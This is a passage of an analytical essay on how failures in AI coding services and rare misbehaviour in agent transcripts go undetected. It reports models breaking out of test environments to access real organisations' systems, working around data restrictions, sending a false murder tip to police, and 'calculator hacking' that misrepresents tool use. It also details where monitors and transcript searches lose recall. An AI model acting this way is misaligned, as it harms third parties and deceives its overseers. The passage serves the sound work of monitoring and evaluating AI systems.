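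Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the engineers already knew the code was faulty. The test doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound code.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, the team removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the limit on 20 April. Anthropic gives no sample size, and one score among many may well drop by 3% through chance, but a drop in both models makes chance less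 likely.

Complaints had started in early March, but at first neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. According to its postmortem, Anthropic was able to find and fix the faults thanks to people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. General complaints were much less useful, because people also complain when nothing has changed.

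After the first episode, Anthropic had promised evaluations to catch faults in how its servers run the models. The new faults arose in the layer above, so evaluations that call the API directly can't detect them. This time the company promised to test every change to the standing instructions on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

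Outsiders have tried to measure performance instead of relying on impressions. One site tested Claude Code every day. In a discussion of the site on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, an Anthropic employee confirmed a separate harness fault that had lasted from 26 to 28 January. But the site apparently ran only 50 tasks, once a day. At a success rate near 50%, chance alone can move such a score by about 14 points either way. A co-author of the benchmark the site used recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times a day.

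### What OpenAI found, and what it didn't

OpenAI had a similar episode with Codex, its coding agent. Complaints rose around the release of a new model in September 2025, although the company's usage figures and its staff's experience showed nothing unusual. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation that followed.

The team first updated the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced the answers. The team also moved everyone at OpenAI to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off for some users). With better tools, they sorted through more than 100 reports a day. A separate group spent a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

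The team investigating Codex found several small faults rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, which the team noticed partly by modelling which users stopped using Codex from hour to hour, and it removed that hardware. Codex also summarises long conversations when space runs out, and evaluations confirmed that accuracy fell with each summary in a session. A fault in the code that restricts output to a permitted form made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also ruled out some possible causes, such as two extra newline characters in every description of the available tools.

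They missed at least one fault that greatly affected some users. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a security precaution that OpenAI had shipped on 1 October, a month before the report. Before starting another program, Codex removed settings that specify where to find the program's software libraries. This made no difference on most computers, but on some machines set up for scientific computing, the program couldn't find its fast mathematical library and used a slow one without reporting an error. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. Fitch also claims that programs that lost access to a graphics chip ran 100 to 300 times slower, but gives no timings for them.

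The precaution ran before logging began, so it did not appear in Codex's logs. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. Fitch's page is partly an advertisement for his skills, but OpenAI confirms the fault in its release notes. OpenAI explained in a note with the fix that it had added the precaution because it "seemed like a prudent thing to do", not because of a known security problem.

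Tibo's team had noticed the model retrying some tasks with longer and longer time limits, and attributed this to the model's persistence. Slow libraries would produce the same pattern, though nobody has shown that they caused these retries.

| Fault | Days in the live service | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 | Worse answers, often many in a row |
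| Corrupted Claude text | 8 | Foreign characters, broken code |
| Most probable token dropped | 10 to 18, depending on the model | Quality that came and went |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 34 | Less thorough work |
| Reasoning deleted on every turn | 15 | Forgetfulness, allowance used up early |
| Length limit | 4 | Slightly worse code |
| Library settings removed by Codex | 100 | Slow programs on some machines |

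The Codex fault lasted longest, and it affected only people with unusual machines. The length limit was removed within four days, partly because Anthropic was already searching for faults when it introduced the limit. In every case, somebody was watching the tool work and could sense that something was wrong. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Claude Code user who points out that in automated workflows, nobody is present to notice a drop in quality and correct course. Complaints would have been a poor way to detect faults in the shop's sorting program, because the staff never see the messages it archives.

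### Who noticed the failures in one small system

Wu's study of a personal-assistant agent is a rare attempt to record who noticed each failure. By June 2026 the system had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and a daily audit of 827 further checks. Wu analysed all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June that reached the live system, had a silent phase in which all automatic indicators looked normal, and ended with a full postmortem.

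A person noticed roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system sent. For example, a digest looked shallow, or the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no programming allowed. These reviews continued to find more failures than the automatic checks did.

The 70% figure partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents. Wu acknowledges that anything a test caught at once never became a silent incident. If a failure counts only when every automatic indicator misses it, people are nearly the only ones left to find it. Wu describes the other channels only with words such as "high" and "rising", so there is no full count to compare the 70% with.

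*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used a broader sample, which included incidents regardless of how they were detected. It found that people such as engineers and customers had reported a lower share, 38.3%, but this was still well above the 13.7% for other cloud services. The study attributes part of the gap to immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. It also notes that many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service, and that it was often users who reported invalid model output.

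Reading the output works well when there is little of it. Someone who reads 30 random answers a week from a large service has about a 21% chance each week of seeing a fault that affects 0.8% of answers, and would still have to recognise it. Wu therefore added a model to critique the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also had two bugs, one of which made it wrongly flag a text as cut short.

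The longest silent phases, up to 60 days, were in places that no test covered, such as the rules of the operating system or the gap between the list of jobs and the jobs that actually ran. Wu concludes that a failure's duration depends on its distance from anyone or anything that observes it, not on how complicated the code is. This is plausible, but Wu reports no measure of complexity that would test it. The true maximum may be much longer than 60 days, because the system was only about three months old and the study couldn't include failures that were still silent when it ended.

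### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the cause of almost every incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts the incident, the amplifier is the flaw that lets the effect spread, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it.

In one incident, an agent finished a job and wrote "task complete" in a file it had named HEARTBEAT.md, a name that the software around the model happened to reserve. Any text in that file made the software instruct the model to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code word from outgoing messages because users weren't supposed to see it. For 13 hours, the model answered every message with the code word, so the user received nothing. The agent's note triggered the fault, the model's ability to write to a control file amplified it, and the filter concealed it by deleting the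 replies.

This division shows what to repair. Telling the agent to choose another file name would deal with the trigger, but another job might write to the same file later. Wu instead blocked the model from writing to any file with a special meaning. In the fabricated platform crisis, too, the most important repair was to the amplifier, the log messages that ended up among the data. Wu traces every repeated failure in the study to a fix that had dealt only with the trigger.

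Anthropic's deleted-reasoning failure fits the same pattern. An idle hour triggered it, a setting that stayed on for the rest of the session amplified it, and a display experiment helped conceal it. But almost any failure can be described this way afterwards, so this example only mildly supports the pattern.

### What audits prevented

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the daily audit had achieved.

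| Question about each incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Could the audit, as it stood beforehand, have caught it fully? | 0 of 15 |
| Could it have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Had nobody thought of checking for anything of that kind? | 12 of 15 |
| Do the checks added afterwards block at least half of a recurrence? | 13 of 15 |

Wu infers that audits stop old failures from returning but don't predict new ones. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because any problem the audit caught before it did harm would not have become one of the 15 incidents. A figure near zero was therefore almost certain. To learn how much the audit prevents, Wu would also have to count the problems it stopped.

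The figure of 13 out of 15 is a judgement about whether the new checks would work, not a count of recurrences they stopped. The finding that 12 of the 15 belonged to categories nobody had considered is more informative. It is consistent with Anthropic's experience, where new evaluations for one layer were followed by faults in another.

Wu recommends repairing each bug, writing a general rule from it, and then building a scanner that searches all the code for violations. No failure covered by a scanner had come back by the end of the study, though some scanners had been running for only weeks. New protections can also fail. A function that Wu wrote to retry failed operations returned an error code that stopped about twenty other scripts halfway through, without triggering an alarm.

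No independent person checked how Wu and the AI model Claude classified the incidents, and Claude also drafted the paper. Wu says proportions from one system with one operator shouldn't be expected to hold elsewhere. Wu offers the high share of human discoveries as proof that a person can outperform a large set of tests, not as a typical value.

### Finding out whether a check still works

The 67 checks passed for months without testing anything because the audit program never ran their code. Each check's code was stored in a settings file. The program looked for it under one field name, but these 67 checks had it under another. The program therefore ran an empty piece of code, which can't produce an error, and recorded a pass.

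Before trusting a new check, Wu introduces the violation it is supposed to detect, confirms that it raises an alarm, and then removes the violation. One new check still passed with the violation in place, and Wu found the other empty checks while investigating why. The same method exposed checks that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and found it in their own text.

*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) did this systematically for a business agent. The researchers made seven copies of one valid record and broke a different rule in each, for example by removing a source link or exceeding a time limit. The checks detected all seven faults, and only the check responsible for the broken rule raised an alarm each time. The original record still passed, so the checks weren't simply rejecting everything. The test shows that those checks were working, but it gives little information about recall,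 the share of real faults that the checks would find. The researchers chose the faults to match the checks, and even if the seven had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a recall as low as 65%.

A planted fault must also have an effect. If a test sends an agent's request to the wrong tool, but that tool returns the same answer as the right one, a monitor that raises no alarm hasn't missed anything. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) therefore requires the wrong tool to behave differently. It also keeps a separate record of when and where each fault occurred, which the researchers can use to score a detector. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) distinguishes this open-ended fault injection, which can reveal unknown problems, from small deliberate changes to a program, which are better for confirming that its tests catch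 known ones.

A check can stop running six months after it was tested by sabotage, and the earlier test won't reveal this. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an audit that had stopped without producing a failure, and a report whose pass rate counted only the checks that returned a result. If ten of 100 checks stop running and the other 90 pass, such a report shows 100%. Comparing the results with a list of expected checks would reveal the missing checks. Several monitors in the same project confirmed only that steps of a backup had taken place. Confirming that a usable backup existed would have required restoring some files from it.

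If a monitor sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, a missing signal can reveal that the monitor has stopped. Wu's watchdog, a program that monitors the others, once crashed on a badly encoded character and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. It now updates a file each time it runs, and a separate job can raise an alarm if the file gets too old. But Wu's whole system runs on one Mac, so a power cut would stop both. A second machine, or an outside service that checks for an hourly message, would detect the outage.

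The alarm also needs a route that doesn't depend on the system it monitors. Wu's gateway carries messages to the user but can't deliver a warning that it has failed, so Wu now sends that warning another way. Someone should test this route too, because a fault such as an expired password can go unnoticed until the route is needed.

A heartbeat shows only that a program ran. The 67 empty checks ran every day and would have sent normal heartbeats, much as the ZooKeeper machines did while their clients couldn't write. A planted case tests more of the chain. The shop could send its sorting program an invented complaint every morning and ask an employee to look for it by ten o'clock. If it didn't arrive, something between the prompt and the staff's screen would have failed, and the shop would know within hours. The invented complaint should be as long and rambling as the one about the kettle, because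 a short one would arrive every morning even while long complaints from real customers went to the archive.

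## Searching large logs for rare misbehaviour

The shop's invented complaint would show whether messages still reach the staff, but it wouldn't expose an agent that issues the right refund and then promises the customer a discount the shop doesn't offer. Here all the software works as designed, and the only evidence of the model's mistake is in the transcript, which records what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. A large AI developer has hundreds of millions of transcripts, too many for people to read, so it has to search them automatically. Three reports that Anthropic published in 2026 show how such searches can go wrong.

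### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. This incident was real, unlike the crisis in Wu's digest. In response, Anthropic checked whether Claude had ever done anything similar and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

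Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, which made up three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts told Claude to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network and said that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

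The review began on 23 July and found all three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for at least 12 weeks. When Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, it reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Complaints exposed most of the faults in Claude's and Codex's services, but the people affected by these incidents didn't know there was anything to complain about.

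Since the search took only a day, most of the delay passed before anyone looked. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling works well for measuring common behaviour but is poorly suited to finding six runs. A random 1% sample would include at least one of the six with probability 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. Even a 10% sample would miss all six more than half the time.

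### The transcripts that the first search missed

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. To disclose quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent for the July search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. They included an incident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

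The July search never examined those transcripts, so a better detector would not have helped. A search's recall is its coverage multiplied by its detector's recall. If a search examines 80% of the bad transcripts and its detector recognises 90% of those, it finds 72% of all the bad transcripts. A perfect detector would raise that only to 80%.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, which included training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

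Using two stages saves computing power because the second stage, which uses more per transcript, processes only a small part of the material. But the second stage can't recover anything the first has discarded, so the choice of filter limits what the scan can show. If a model deleted files inside its own test environment and didn't use the internet, the first stage would probably discard the transcript. The scan is therefore evidence about incidents that involved the internet, and much weaker evidence about other misbehaviour.

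Anthropic also changed its view of the causes. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

### A false tip that went to spam

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases such as models submitting forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data access. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents, so they don't contradict the September finding.

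Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) both date the tip to 18 July. The Straits Times attributes the later dates to the police, and Fortune confirms when the police learned of the tip.

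| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not noticed the tip themselves, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter prevented most of the harm, but Wu would also call it a concealer. If a detective had spent a morning on the tip, the police might have traced it and complained to Anthropic in July.

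### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches every bad transcript and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On 481 million transcripts, it would raise 481,000 false alarms. If the seven runs involved in the four known incidents were the only bad ones, about one alarm in 69,000 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person about 20 years.

In general, let p be the share of transcripts that are bad, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

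p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f has to be about as small as p × r, the share of runs that are bad times the recall. With seven bad runs in 481 million and perfect recall, that means one false alarm in 69 million harmless transcripts. Such a rate would be hard to verify because, by the rule of three, it would take about 200 million harmless transcripts without a false alarm.

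Filtering first makes the numbers manageable:

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 481 million transcripts | False alarms in 9.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,810,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.1% | 481,000 | 9,200 |
| 0.01% | 48,100 | 920 |
| 0.001% | 4,810 | 92 |

A few people could check 9,200 alarms in a couple of months, but the right-hand column is probably too optimistic. The harmless transcripts that pass the filter look more like real incidents than the ones it removes, so a detector that rarely flags ordinary chats may flag many of these harmless transcripts.

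Anthropic ran the transcripts of three incidents through its classifiers for stopping customers from using Claude for hacking. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, which would easily have ended the sessions. But many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, while it was still doing its assigned exercise. The classifiers were reacting to hacking in general, so they would presumably flag harmless runs of the same tests too. For that reason, Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations.

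Reviewers can also lower recall by dismissing a detector's correct warnings. In its August report, Anthropic says that human reviewers sometimes mistook correct warnings about flawed training environments for false positives, which left the flaws in training for longer. Those warnings concerned training tasks, not transcripts, but people who check thousands of alarms about transcripts could easily make the same mistake. A model's stated reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

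### How much four out of four proves

The September scan found all four known incidents again. If its recall is r, the chance of finding all four is r^4. Setting r^4 = 0.05 gives r = 0.47, so the result supports only the conclusion that recall is above about 47%, at 95% confidence. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

| Known cases, all found | Lowest recall still plausible (95% bound) |
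|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Even 47% is generous, because the calculation assumes the four are an independent sample of all incidents. Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan, and would surely have changed a scan that missed one. An earlier search had already found them, so they are probably easier to find than the average incident.

The scan found no fifth incident, which still limits how many more there are likely to be. If recall is 47% and the scanned logs contained k further incidents, the chance of missing all of them is 0.53^k, assuming the misses are independent. This is about 8% for four incidents and 4% for five, so the scan could plausibly have missed up to four. At 90% recall, it could plausibly have missed only one. The scan is therefore good evidence against dozens of further incidents of this kind, but weak evidence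 against two or three.

Testing a monitor on a few known incidents gives only a rough estimate of its recall. Anthropic found that a classifier built to block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents it examined. That result is compatible with a true recall from about 9% to 99%.

### Planted cases

A developer that has found only four real cases can test its search on artificial ones. It writes transcripts that contain the misbehaviour, or has a model act it out in a sealed environment, and then checks how many the search finds. Suppose it plants 100 transcripts. The first stage passes 96 of them, the second flags 84 of those, and human reviewers confirm 80. The recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%. The second stage loses the most cases, so it is the one to improve. If the same search has found eight real incidents, the best estimate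 of the total is 8 / 0.8, or ten.

To test whether a search covers all the transcripts, a developer has to run the planted case as an ordinary evaluation and let the usual software store the transcript. The search then has to find it among all the others. If Anthropic had instead added planted cases directly to the 141,006 runs it searched in July, it would have learned nothing about the set it had left out.

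Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of misbehaviour their designers thought of. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, so its planted cases would probably have left out that situation too. People also miss fewer targets when targets are common, so a large batch of planted cases may make human reviewers' recall look higher than it usually is. It helps to add a few at a time, without telling the reviewers, and to keep a separate list so that nobody later counts them as real.

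Realistic planted cases would be useful for a decision Anthropic faced in October. According to The Straits Times, the company turned off internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviours like these". If "reliably" means at least 95% of the time, the monitoring would have to catch 59 out of 59 planted cases, or a slightly smaller share of a larger number, to show this with 95% confidence.

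Reading a random sample of the transcripts the search discarded doesn't work for misbehaviour this rare. The first stage of the September scan discarded about 472 million transcripts. If people read 10,000 of those and found nothing wrong, the rate of bad transcripts could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three, or about 140,000 transcripts.

### A second search

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Two searches of the same logs can be combined in the same way. Suppose search A finds 20 incidents and search B finds 15, of which 12 are also on A's list. B has found 12 of A's 20, so its recall is about 60%. If 15 incidents are 60% of the total, the total is 25. Together the searches have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so about two are missing. The general formula is

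total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

The formula works only if the two searches are independent, meaning that a case found by one is no easier for the other to find than any other case. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious cases. For example, there might be ten obvious incidents, which both searches find, and 40 subtle ones, of which each search finds a different four. Each search then finds 14 incidents, ten of them shared, so the formula estimates a total of 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20. The searches have found 18 between them, so the developer would conclude that about two are missing, when in fact 32 are.

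Anthropic's searches in July and September can't be combined in this way, because the people who designed the second knew the results of the first, and the fourth incident was in transcripts that the first didn't cover. METR's investigation could provide a better comparison. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could search them using its own methods. METR's search would be more independent of Anthropic's if it used a different model to read the transcripts, because two copies of Claude are likely to overlook the same things.

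### Looking for a behaviour nobody has named

Anthropic knew what kind of misbehaviour it was looking for. Finding a kind that nobody has thought of is harder, as Wu's audits showed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses ordinary ChatGPT conversations to look for such misbehaviour. Three of the researchers published earlier work on the idea in December 2025.

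The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another model as a grader to count how often each kind occurs.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

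The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It identified one significant new kind of misbehaviour, which appeared with GPT-5.1 and which the researchers call "calculator hacking". The model would use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The sum may well have been right, so checking the answer wouldn't reveal that the model hadn't searched for it.

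The researchers established only after GPT-5.1's release that the audit would have found calculator hacking beforehand. They describe this as limited evidence of the method's sensitivity because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. Even this behaviour was rare in real traffic, where the graders found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. At these rates, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 cases per 100,000, nearly doubling the figure for GPT-5.2.

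The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. Repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have given a forecast only 3.2 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service, which they say they have since addressed. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It was more useful for the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, and was more accurate than that assumption for eight of them.

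The researchers also worked out how rare a new behaviour could be before they might miss it. They assumed that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, which for GPT-5.4 was about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs 20 times per sample on average will occur fewer than ten times in about one sample in 200. If there are up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. Twenty in 700,000 is about 2.9 per 100,000, and the researchers found nothing new above that rate in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

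The assumption about the audit is the weak point, and nobody has tested it with planted behaviours. If the audit needs 100 examples to detect a pattern, the threshold rises to about 18 per 100,000. Calculator hacking at GPT-5.2's rate would then be too rare for the audit to find reliably.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses the method alongside targeted tests. The method would probably miss incidents as rare as Anthropic's, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The main study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests through the API, so it would not have covered a program like the shop's.

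Agents are a further problem because their tools change real data, and the developer can't let an unreleased model repeat those actions. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool replies. When a third model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. That is promising, but it doesn't prove that the agent would behave the same way with real tools.

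### What incident reports leave out

An incident report can describe only what somebody found, so a company that searches its logs thoroughly will report more of its incidents than one that doesn't. Suppose one developer has ten incidents and finds half of them, while another has 30 and finds a tenth. The first reports five and the second three, so the second looks safer despite having three times as many incidents. Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Until they do, readers can learn little about the companies' models by comparing their totals.

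A count also needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can greatly change the resulting rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs.

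| Search | Runs with misbehaviour | Runs examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

These rates don't mean that Claude behaved thousands of times better in Anthropic's tests, because the institute was running a hacking exercise and had deliberately given the model internet access, while most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came from situations in which nothing similar was likely to happen. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the model had both the opportunity and a reason to misbehave. For example, four of the six runs in the July report were repetitions of one evaluation. If Anthropic ran that evaluation only five times, the model nearly always attacked the real company, but if Anthropic ran it 5,000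 times, the model almost never did.

As in Wu's study, the reported detection delays leave out failures that nobody has found yet, so they are too short on average. In July, the longest delay Anthropic knew of was under four months. By September it was at least six months, because of an incident that was already in the logs when the July report came out. The longest known delay could grow again, since a report written in 2027 could include a failure from 2025.

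It also helps to know how a failure was discovered. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July search, and preparations for an outside investigation led to the discovery of the fourth incident. Neither discovery came from a routine check, so a developer can't assume that its routine checks would have found these failures later. That would be easier to judge if reports gave the date of the failure, the date of its discovery and the reason somebody looked.

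### When the legal clock starts

Two American states set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, and both depend on when the developer learns of the incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

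New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the bill the legislature passed in 2025, the 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When the governor announced an amended version that December, her office described the limit as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred". Neither wording sets a deadline for a failure that nobody has discovered, but the difference could matter in a long investigation, since a developer may have good reason to suspect an incident weeks before it is sure.

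The false tip shows how this would work, although it was far too minor to count. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's other incidents from 2026 would probably fall outside it too. Anthropic told the police nine days after it discovered the tip, which would have met a 15-day limit but missed a 72-hour one. Both limits would have run from 28 September, when the tip was already 72 days old.

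Developers could not meet a deadline that ran from the incident if nobody knew about the failure. But a deadline that runs from discovery gives them no reason to look, and a developer that searches its logs may acquire duties that a less careful competitor avoids. Lawmakers could reduce that competitor's advantage by requiring developers to search regularly and to publish what they searched and what share of planted cases they found. Otherwise, an incident like the one from January could go unnoticed in the logs indefinitely without the developer missing either deadline.
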